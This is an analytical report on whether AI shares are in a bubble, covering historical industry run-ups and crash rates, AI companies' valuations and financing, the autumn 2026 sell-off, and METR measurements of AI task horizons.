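A two-year return of zero is still poor. American industries normally beat Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, by about 21% over two years, but after a run-up they trailed bills by about 10%. The whole stock market did equally badly, so these figures are better evidence that run-ups happen when shares in general are expensive than that the booming industry is especially overpriced. Selling the booming industry and buying everything else gave only partial protection, because the market as a whole lost 13% over two years in the 21 cases that ended in a crash.

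Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count outside the United States, using broader industry groups, and found 107 run-ups in 31 countries between 1987 and 2012. Of these, 53 (50%) crashed. This is a useful but not fully independent check, because many countries had the same internet boom in the late 1990s and the same commodity boom in 2007.

### The rise before the fall

Even an investor who knew that a crash was likely would have found it hard to profit from one. In the 21 American run-ups that crashed, shares rose another 30% on average after they first qualified as a run-up, and peaked about six months later. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999 and then rose 113% over the next 17 months. Someone who sold $100 of these shares short in March 1999 would have been down $113 at the peak. Most short sellers would have run out of money or given up before two years had passed, and someone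 who held on that long would have made only $32, before the cost of borrowing the shares.

The timing of the crash affected buyers' returns most in the first year. In nine of the 21 cases, the crash began within three months of the industry qualifying, and buyers lost 41% on average in a year. In the other 12, they gained 22%. After two years the difference had mostly gone, with average losses of 49% in the first group and 37% in the second. Greenwood and colleagues found that it was almost impossible to beat the market over one year by selling after a run-up. Over two years or more, selling did help if the seller also used other warning signs, although the test relied on signs already known to have worked.

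Waiting for prices to start falling before selling was risky too. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry's stocks fell at least 20% in a single month.

### Health care after 1978

Health-care shares qualified as a run-up in April 1978. They rose only 4% over the next year but were up 70% after two years, and never fell more than 12% from a high. In April 1980 they qualified again, and over the following two years they rose another 124%. An investor who bought $100 of these shares in April 1978, after they had already doubled, had about $381 four years later. (The text of the paper says that the shares rose by more than 65% a year for three years after April 1978. Its own table implies about 25% a year.)

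Software did even better at first, gaining 128% in the two years after August 1978. Histories of bubbles don't usually include either industry, because neither had a bubble. But an investor looking at a price chart at the time would have seen that the industry's stock prices had more than doubled in two years, as in March 1999.

Selling health-care shares in 1978 wasn't necessarily a mistake given what was known. If roughly half of such industries crash, a cautious investor can reasonably sell, even though they will often miss a large gain.

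### Larger rises and more frequent crashes

The crash rate depends heavily on how far shares have already risen. The table gives results for different thresholds. Shares had to clear each threshold both in absolute terms and relative to the market.

| Rise over two years | American run-ups | Crashed | Outside the US | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
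| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The usual crash rate over any two-year period was 14% in America and 24% elsewhere. After prices doubled, the risk was nearly four times the usual rate in America but only about twice as high elsewhere.

Volatility may explain part of the crash risk after a run-up, because industries with volatile shares are more likely to move sharply in either direction. But Greenwood and colleagues found evidence that it isn't the full explanation. Volatility alone should also make large gains more common after bigger run-ups, yet 18% of American industries went on to beat Treasury bills by at least 40% over two years after a doubling, and only 13% did after a 150% rise. Among industries with equally volatile shares, those that had just doubled were also much more likely to crash.

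The figures for the largest rises are the least certain because they come from only 15 industries. Twelve of them (80%) crashed, and a standard 95% confidence interval for small samples puts the crash rate between about 55% and 93%.

### What distinguished the run-ups that crashed

Greenwood and colleagues compared 11 features of the industries when they qualified. The table gives the average for seven of these. Turnover is the portion of a company's shares that changes hands in a month. The table shows turnover and volatility as ranks from 0 to 100 among all American shares.

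| Feature | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 | −3 |
| Companies that had recently issued many new shares | 34% | 22% |
| Acceleration, in percentage points | 123 | 91 |
| Extra return on younger companies' shares | +5 points | −2 points |
| Book value as a portion of market value | 29% | 44% |
| Price of the whole market, relative to ten years of earnings | 25 | 19 |
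| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 |

Acceleration measures how much of the rise came in the second year. Suppose two industries both go from 100 to 200 in two years. One is at 150 after the first year, so its acceleration is 50 points. The other is at 105, so its acceleration is 95 points, and it is more likely to crash.

The paper's tables show that turnover was equally high whether or not a crash followed, even though heavy trading is often taken as a sign of a bubble and the paper's abstract includes turnover among the features that help to forecast a crash. In America, sales were also growing fast in both groups, so investors couldn't tell which booms would crash by checking that an industry had real customers.

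The paper also says that run-ups involving younger companies were more likely to crash. That was true outside the United States, but American industries that crashed had older companies on average. In the United States, the warning sign was that younger companies' shares had risen faster than those of older companies in the same industry.

Testing 11 features makes it easy to find a pattern by luck. Even if none of them mattered and they were unrelated to one another, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Greenwood and colleagues report that only acceleration remains statistically significant in the American data after a strict correction for this problem. The first six features in the table remain significant under a looser correction, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings may be false. New share issues were a weaker sign outside the United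 States, where the level of volatility was the strongest sign.

These are differences between averages, and the two groups overlap a lot. The gap in new share issues, for instance, is smaller than the normal variation among the run-ups that didn't crash. The features can raise or lower the odds of a crash but can't identify which industry will have one.

### Counting technologies

Many of the 40 run-ups, such as those in tobacco, textiles, restaurants and coal, had little to do with new technology. Other researchers have started from a list of technologies instead.

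*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in about 73% of them. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that become more useful as more products are made to work with them. Companies usually sold new shares during the bubble, as they did in Greenwood and colleagues' data.

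That 73% isn't directly comparable with 53%, because Greenwood and colleagues counted how many booms crashed, while Sorescu and colleagues counted how many innovations had a bubble. Sorescu and colleagues also chose innovations that are known to have mattered, so their list leaves out most of the failed inventions that an investor in 1900 also had to choose among.

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) uses a much longer list. For the research firm Exponential View, Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies from three centuries and identified about 200 booms that required a physical build-out. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

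Three-quarters of 200 is 150, or about 19% of the 800 technologies. So the figure is 75% for technologies already having a build-out boom and about 19% for new technologies in general. The first figure is more relevant to AI, because companies are already building data centers on an enormous scale.

Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts in two ways: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is funding the construction. But they estimate that AI companies, unlike those in past busts, have not yet built ahead of demand from paying customers. They don't define in their summary how large a rise counts as a boom or how large a fall counts as a bust, so the 75% can't be compared directly with a figure based on a 40% threshold.

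### Four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch, whose work on internet start-ups came up earlier, looked at 58 technologies to see why some produced bubbles and others didn't. They concluded that four conditions matter:

- **Uncertainty.** Nobody knows how the technology will make money, or which companies will make it.
- **Pure plays.** Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on the technology. If only large, diversified companies develop it, even wild enthusiasm has little effect on any share price.
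- **Inexperienced investors.** New people enter the market, and they are more easily carried away.
- **A shared story.** A simple and convincing account of the future leads many people to make the same bet at once.

They scored technologies from 0 to 8 on how likely these conditions were to produce a bubble. In the *Wired* article *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, Merchant (2025) applied the scale to AI with help from Goldfarb, who gave AI a score of 8.

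The second condition is the most useful because anyone can check it before a boom starts. It also explains a gap in all studies of share prices, since a technology developed entirely inside large companies can't produce a measurable run-up, even if those companies waste a lot of money on it. The third is weak evidence because Goldfarb and Kirsch made it part of their definition of a bubble. Someone scoring a technology during a boom also already knows that its shares have soared, and may be more inclined to judge the story convincing and the investors naive. A score of 8 suggests that conditions favor a bubble, but it doesn't show when the bubble would end or how likely a crash is.

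### Deutsche Bank's five signals

In late 2026 Deutsche Bank published a study of 19 technologies over more than 200 years, including railways, electricity and semiconductors. The study tests for five signals that the trade in a technology's shares may be near its peak. 财联社's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, lists the signals and gives the bank's reading for AI.

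| Signal | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading shares have doubled in two years | Yes |
| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% in that time | Yes |
| Price relative to long-run earnings is over 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| The largest leading companies have pulled ahead, so that an index weighted by size beats an equally weighted one by 25% in two years | No |
| The number of leading shares has doubled in three years | No |

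In earlier technology cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the analysts as saying that more signals have historically meant a higher chance of a steep fall, though not necessarily an imminent one. (Werther also includes the market's growing concentration among the signals. In 财联社's account it is a separate finding.)

Three out of five signals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first two both measure a steep rise in share prices. Together they are close to Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up, with a lower threshold for beating the market. The bank has in effect found that AI shares have risen a lot and that shares are expensive. The 67% also can't come from many cases, since the study covers only 19 technologies.

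The fourth signal is also hard to reconcile with Greenwood and colleagues' results. Deutsche Bank sees a warning when the largest companies lead the rise, but in the American run-ups the warning sign was younger companies rising fastest. Both could be true, since a young company can be very large, but an investor watching for one sign might miss the other.

Deutsche Bank bases its estimate of timing on past information technologies, whose shares beat the market by a median of between 10% and 28% a year in the five years after launch. The lead peaked after about 5.4 years, and half of it had typically disappeared by the tenth year. The bank dates AI from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would put the peak in the spring of 2028. But counting from June 2020, when OpenAI first let outside developers use its earlier model GPT-3, would put the peak in November 2025. This peak is also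 relative to the rest of the market, so AI shares could fall before then along with other shares, or keep rising afterwards but more slowly than the others.

According to 财联社, the analysts also found some reassuring signs. Past shake-outs usually began with something outside the industry, such as a recession or a shortage of financing, and the analysts thought both unlikely in the near future. They had seen hardly any of the bankruptcies and rescue mergers that are common when an industry matures. AI shares made up about 30% of the value of America's 100 largest companies, down from 37% in 2025. Among the technologies in the study, only railways had a larger share, at almost 80%, in a much less diversified economy.

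The absence of bankruptcies is weak evidence. In the telecom boom, most of the large failures came well after share prices had peaked.

### Whole stock markets

Crashes look much rarer in studies of whole countries' stock markets. Goetzmann (2016), in *Bubble Investing*, examined what happened after stock markets around the world doubled, using data since the start of the 20th century. The chance that a market then lost those gains was about 10%, only slightly higher than the chance of an equally large fall at any other time. Goetzmann argued that people study the booms that ended in crashes and forget the rest.

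A national market is more diversified than an industry, so an index of the whole British market would have fallen less than railway shares did when they collapsed in the 1840s. Goetzmann also required a larger fall, because a market that has doubled must lose half its value to give back its gains. Greenwood and colleagues add that they look for a 40% fall at any point in two years, even if the shares rose further first, whereas Goetzmann measures returns over a period.

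### Why the rates differ

The last of these differences is large. The table shows the results of four tests on the same 40 American run-ups, using the returns Greenwood and colleagues list for each.

| What counts as a bad ending | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years | 21 | 53% |
| Shares lower after two years than when the industry qualified | 23 | 58% |
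| Shares at least 40% lower after two years | 13 | 33% |
| Shares at least 50% lower after two years | 8 | 20% |

The industries are the same in every row. The last row is fairly close to Goetzmann's 10%, and part of the remaining gap is probably due to the difference between industries and whole markets. Precious-metal shares, which qualified in December 1979, count as a crash in the first row although they were still 9% higher after two years. Aircraft makers, which qualified in October 1939, don't count as a crash although they were 8% lower after two years.

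The length of the period matters as much. An American industry has a 14% chance of a crash in any two years. If each two-year period were independent of the last, the chance of at least one crash in ten years, even without a boom, would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%, the same as the crash rate after a doubling. A study that counts crashes up to ten years later will therefore find that many booms crashed, and so will one that measures the fall from peak to trough without a time limit. But a short period can miss slow declines, like that of British railway shares after 1845.

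The estimated chance of a crash also depends on how a boom is defined. When Greenwood and colleagues looked only at how far an industry had beaten the market, without also requiring its shares to have doubled, they estimated about a 35% chance of a crash for an industry that had beaten the market by 100%.

Estimates of how often booms crash can also be too high because crashes are better remembered. Suppose that 100 technologies have a boom and 30 of them crash. If historians write about 90% of the crashes and 20% of the other booms, they will describe 27 crashes and 14 booms that ended quietly. Someone who reads all 41 accounts will conclude that about two-thirds of booms crash, when the true share is 30%. A rule that identifies booms by share prices avoids this problem, because it picks out health care in 1978 as easily as software in 1999. Lists of technologies are more prone to it, particularly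 for the period before good share-price records, when a boom that caused no trouble may have left little trace.

### How much 40 cases can tell

Even with a fixed definition, 40 is a small number. For a rate p based on n independent cases, a rough 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.525 and n = 40, this gives 0.525 ± 0.155, so the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

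But the cases aren't independent. Chemicals and electrical equipment both qualified in January 1929 and utilities followed in July, and all three crashed because the whole market did. The 40 run-ups come from only 25 calendar years. If we group each run-up with the next whenever they are less than two years apart, there are just 14 groups.

| Independent cases | Range for the crash rate |
|---|---|
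| 40 run-ups | 37% to 68% |
| 25 calendar years | 33% to 72% |
| 14 groups | 26% to 79% |

The last row is too pessimistic, because industries in the same group often had different outcomes. For example, six of the eight industries that qualified between 1965 and 1968 didn't crash. Still, all three ranges lie well above 14%, so the finding that a run-up makes a crash more likely is much more certain than the 53% figure.

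Sixteen of the 40 run-ups were in industries that can reasonably be called technological for their time: cars, chemicals, electrical equipment, utilities, aircraft, drugs, measuring instruments, electronics, and computer hardware and software. Eight of the sixteen crashed, which is close to the overall rate, though a different definition of technology would change the count slightly. This evidence is thinner than it looks, because all eight that crashed belonged to just two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. The other eight qualified as run-ups in eight different years between 1939 and 1992.

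## How AI companies are valued and financed

Money in the AI industry passes through four kinds of company. People and businesses pay model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers rent computing from large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and from smaller data-center owners that investors call neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. The cloud companies and neoclouds buy chips, many of them from Nvidia. In early December 2026 Nvidia was making enormous profits, but investors doubted that the developers would earn enough to keep paying for computing.

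### Prices and profits along the chain

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products, and other customers, including the neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

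The table compares Nvidia with the two leading model developers. Revenue is annualized, which for Nvidia and Anthropic means multiplying the latest quarter by four. Nvidia's market value is based on its lowest share price in November. Anthropic's value comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from anintent, a website that cites TechCrunch.

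| Company | Market value | Yearly revenue | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, at $125 a share | $3.0 trillion | $463 billion | 6.5 |
| Anthropic, at its offer price of $83 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, at its March 2026 funding round | $852 billion | $50 billion | 17 |

At $125, Nvidia shares cost less than 12 times a year's profit per share, compared with 72 times for RCA at its 1929 peak. But Nvidia's profit depends on how much its customers build. If that profit fell by 60%, as American telecom investment did after 2000, the same share price would be 29 times profit.

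Anthropic's price depends much more on growth. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, of 40% to 50%. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 65% a year from its current level. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter, so the margin assumption looked reasonable. If the margin fell below 35%, a fair price would be 70% to 81% lower. In November, investors paid about 55% more than the May price.

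Large cloud companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 (Tiarsmith, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, 2026). Unlike the developers, they also have large businesses that don't depend on AI. The neoclouds are much smaller and have less to fall back on. IREN, a data-center owner, was aiming for revenue of more than $4 billion a year by the end of January 2027 (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026), an amount that Nvidia takes in over about three days.

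### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on November 2, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
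| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion. Leaving out the donations makes sense if they are unusual, but pay in shares is a regular cost that falls on the other shareholders. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, an early sign of the competition that Amodei and Patel had argued about.

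Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for two shares, worth $50 each. If the shares rise to $80, the note is worth $160, and the company records a $60 loss though it has paid out no cash. The loss is real for the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of a more valuable company, but it isn't a sign that the business is doing badly. Anthropic's charge was large because investors' estimates of its value had risen sharply.

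Amazon put $8 billion into these notes between 2023 and 2025 and was exchanging them for nonvoting shares in 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Such revaluations made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of 2026, when its revenue was $33.2 billion (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

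The filing also lists $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the dates from which the yearly averages can be calculated.

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
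| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can cover the first year's payments. They roughly equal its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised at least another $81 billion by selling shares. The next three years are harder because the payments average 1.7 times its current yearly revenue, before salaries and other costs. Revenue has been growing fast enough that Anthropic could plausibly meet them, but it would run out of money if sales stalled at today's level.

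About $214 billion of the total is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total also leaves out contracts without fixed amounts, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150–175 billion. Some of the long contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay for the computing even if it doesn't use it. Still, these commitments run for almost twenty years, so they are far below the $1 trillion a year that Amodei told Patel would be a fatal bet.

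### Amazon's investment in its customer

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $5 billion paid immediately and the rest depending on milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years (inter.capital). Amazon had already invested $8 billion, so its money could pay for at most a third of those purchases. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

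Amazon's investment in Anthropic, a large customer, resembles the loans that Lucent made to telecom companies in the 1990s, but Amazon mostly bought shares, which Anthropic can't default on. Amazon gains if Anthropic does well, but if Anthropic does badly, Amazon's stake loses value just as Anthropic cuts its orders. Cape Fear Advisors also found a credit facility in Amazon's accounts that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic, which is much closer to Lucent's vendor financing.

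Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models on their cloud platforms, according to a company statement reproduced by GIC, an Anthropic investor. Some of Anthropic's sales therefore pass through companies that also supply its computing.

### A loan secured on chips

A single deal from the summer of 2026 combined four of the financing methods now common in AI: private credit, an off-balance-sheet entity, a loan secured on chips, and a long lease. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how it was supposed to work:

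1. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arrange about $36 billion of debt for a new legal entity. This is private credit, because the money comes from investment funds and similar lenders rather than from banks or a public bond sale.
2. The entity uses the money to buy TPUs, Google's own AI chips.
3. It leases the chips to Anthropic, which puts them in data centers in four states. The rent pays the lenders.
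4. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, promises the safest group of lenders some protection if the chips turn out to be worth too little.

The deal would keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, like the shadow borrowing that the BIS describes. In June, Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed. Investors in Anthropic still have some information about what it owes, because the $895 billion of commitments includes leases. Shareholders in the Brighton railway had no such total.

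The lenders hold two main classes of notes: about $31 billion of A notes, which come first, and $4.5 billion of B notes, which get nothing until the A notes are safe. If Anthropic stopped paying soon after the start and the lenders had to sell the chips, the proceeds would go first to the holders of the A notes.

| The chips sell for | B notes lose | A notes lose, before Broadcom's help |
|---|---|---|
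| $33 billion | $2.5 billion | nothing |
| $25 billion | $4.5 billion | $6 billion |
| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $16 billion |

The last row is plausible because the lenders would probably be selling when nobody wanted more AI chips. Broadcom would then have to honor its promise while its own sales were falling.

A long contract also protects the supplier only as far as its exit terms allow. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. But inter.capital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX and anyone lending against the contract can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time.

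### If demand disappoints or chips age quickly

If demand for AI disappoints, the developers' shareholders would lose first, because take-or-pay contracts keep costs up while revenue falls short. Neoclouds, which often depend on a few large tenants, would be next, followed by their lenders. Cloud companies would be left with spare capacity and less valuable stakes in the developers, but they could probably absorb the losses. Nvidia would lose sales, and it also has supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The new total equals more than three years of its production costs at the current rate.

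If demand holds up but chips age faster than expected, Nvidia may do well, because its customers have to replace them sooner. The losses fall on whoever owns the old chips or has promised to keep renting them. An owner who spends $100 million on chips, rents them out for $35 million a year and pays $10 million a year for power and staff needs four years to recover the purchase price, before interest and taxes.

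| Chips earn this rent for | Yearly cost of the chips | Yearly profit before interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.7 million | $8.3 million |
| 4 years | $25 million | nothing |
| 3 years | $33.3 million | −$8.3 million |

An owner who assumes the chips will last six years will report a profit in each of the first three, whatever happens later. If the chips become worthless after those three years, they will have brought in $75 million after running costs, so an owner who had borrowed $80 million couldn't repay the loan. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which let each optical fiber carry more data, caused similar trouble for fiber owners.

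So far, computing capacity seems scarce. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which buyers don't do when many chips are idle. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that Micron, which makes memory chips, had already sold 75% of its 2027 output by late November. This scarcity is good for the owners of chips now in use, but it helps little in valuing chips that will arrive in 2028.

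### Revenue against the cost of data centers

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service today, so by this measure the industry has no construction gap yet. But companies have committed to many more data centers over the next two years. To cover those, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, reaching about 2.7 times today's level after two years.

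The next table shows what slower or faster growth would mean, assuming companies build everything they have committed to and 64% growth is just enough to cover the cost.

| Yearly revenue growth | Portion of the cost covered after two years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 149% |

Even 50% growth, which would be excellent in most industries, leaves a sixth of the cost uncovered. Companies can adjust somewhat by canceling orders for chips that haven't arrived. British railways had less choice in 1846 because they were already halfway through digging their tunnels.

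Recent growth figures are mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but OpenAI's barely changed between September and November. Nvidia's data-center sales grew 110%, but those sales are part of the cost that data centers have to recover, so they don't show that the data centers will be profitable. Telecom investors similarly mistook growth in UUNet's capacity for growth in traffic.

The 143% figure also depends on where the revenue comes from. Anthropic's payments to Amazon count as revenue for Amazon's data centers, even if part of the money came from Amazon or another investor. If more than 30% of infrastructure revenue came from investors, customers' own money would not cover the full cost. Amazon could supply as much as a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, but that is one deal, and the industry has many customers who pay out of their own earnings.

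### Sharma's case that the boom is fragile

Circular payments of this kind are central to an essay that Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Sharma believes AI has promise. About 30% of Americans were using it less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, which he puts at five times the rate for smartphones, the internet or electricity at the same stage. He thinks this promise has drawn in too much money, and he sees four excesses at once: prices are too high, too many people own the shares, companies are investing too much, and they have borrowed too much.

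Two of his three main arguments about fragility concern financing. First, technology giants invest in AI companies that then buy the giants' services, which makes revenue look stronger than it is. Second, the big cloud companies' debts are growing, and leases and other obligations outside their accounts will add around $3 trillion over the next ten years. That averages $300 billion a year, about as much as the Bank of England's forecast for AI-related bonds in 2026. If both figures are right, investors who look only at the bonds are missing about half of the new borrowing.

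The third part concerns the US government's deficit, which is more than 6% of GDP. When a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the extra money has to end up with someone, and Sharma attributes more than half of corporate profits to that money. This is the weakest part because it rests on an accounting identity, in which profits equal investment plus the deficit plus several other items. The identity always holds, but we can't use it to work out how far profits would fall if the deficit shrank, because the other items would change too.

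Sharma expects the bond market to end the boom. If lenders demand higher long-term interest rates, AI companies won't be able to keep expanding, and their shares could plunge. He expects many of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups to disappear, while the survivors continue developing the technology. His reasoning is sound, since higher rates raise the cost of building and lower the present value of distant profits. He doesn't say when this would happen or at what interest rate.

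Sharma's and Exponential View's claims are mostly compatible. The 143% figure covers data centers that already have customers, while Sharma worries about how companies will pay for those that don't. Data centers in use can cover their costs today while the companies building more still depend on lenders to get through the next two years.

### The comparison with railroads

A Brookings Institution paper projects that the AI build-out will cost $9 trillion through 2032, an average of 3.22% of GDP, according to Tiarsmith, compared with 2.24% for American railroad investment in the nineteenth century. If the spending lasts about eight years, as the dollar figure suggests, it would total roughly 26% of a year's GDP. On Odlyzko's figures, Britain's railway booms cost about 40% of a year's GDP in the 1840s and 20% in the 1860s, and the American telecom boom cost 1.5%. If the projection is right,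 the AI build-out is similar in size to the railway booms, and the much smaller telecom boom is a poor guide to how much damage a bust could do.

The $9 trillion is only a projection, though, while the railroad figure is money that people spent. If investors lose confidence in 2027, they will never spend most of the $9 trillion. Chips also wear out or become outdated within years, while a railway can carry trains for a century. That makes AI investment riskier, because owners have less time to earn their money back. It may also shorten a glut, since surplus chips don't stay useful for decades.

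### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite and Nvidia both reached record highs on October 6, 2026. By November 20, the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5%, costing Nvidia's shareholders more than $2.5 trillion (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value by November 5. The declines at all three companies would count as crashes by the standard used for industries, but the Nasdaq's would not.

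Investors gave several reasons, and they changed as the weeks went by.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that American interest rates rose late in the summer, which raised doubts about whether the neoclouds could keep borrowing. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record in early November.

On November 3 the Democrats won the midterm elections, and voters in many places backed limits on data centers. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% two days later. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity that America was due to add in 2028. That is a good reason to sell shares in Nvidia and in companies with half-built sites, but not to sell every AI share, because fewer new data centers would make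 the existing ones more valuable.

Nvidia also had troubles of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, and Bomey writes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into Nvidia's accounting. The shares closed at $173.73 the day before he resigned, fell as low as $125, and rose 30% in a day when he returned on November 23. Demand for chips can't have changed that much over a weekend, so the scandal clearly explains part of the fall. But Bomey's percentages imply that the shares had already lost more than a quarter of their value before he left.

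Anthropic's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion on November 19. The share price briefly reached $115 that day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)). On November 24, the fourth day of trading, the shares fell below their offering price of $83.

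By December 4 investors were mainly worried about revenue. OpenAI had ended November with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter, after a muted response to its newest model. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% that day to 24,187, Nvidia fell 7.8%, and the cloud company Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that long-term interest rates fell and that most American shares rose during the day, so the bond market didn't cause the sell-off this time. Investors were selling AI companies in particular, because they doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the chips and data centers.

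## Whether AI share prices have outrun the technology

AI shares rose several-fold after 2022, but AI itself also improved very quickly. The table gives three examples from *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026). TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips for Nvidia and others.

| Company | Earlier price | Later price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $18, January 2023 | $147, November 2024 | 8-fold |
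| Broadcom | $47, November 2022 | $325, October 2025 | 7-fold |
| TSMC | $64, October 2022 | over $300, December 2025 | almost 5-fold |

Whether these share prices have outrun the technology depends on how the technology is measured. By the best-known measure, AI's abilities have grown faster than the price of any of these shares. AI's effects on what people produce are much smaller, and its effects on the economy are smaller still.

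### What AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to the models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

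The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. At that rate, horizons would have grown by about a third between October 6 and November 20, while Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value and at one point fell below their price of two years earlier.

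The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A shift that large would turn a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62.

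Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones.

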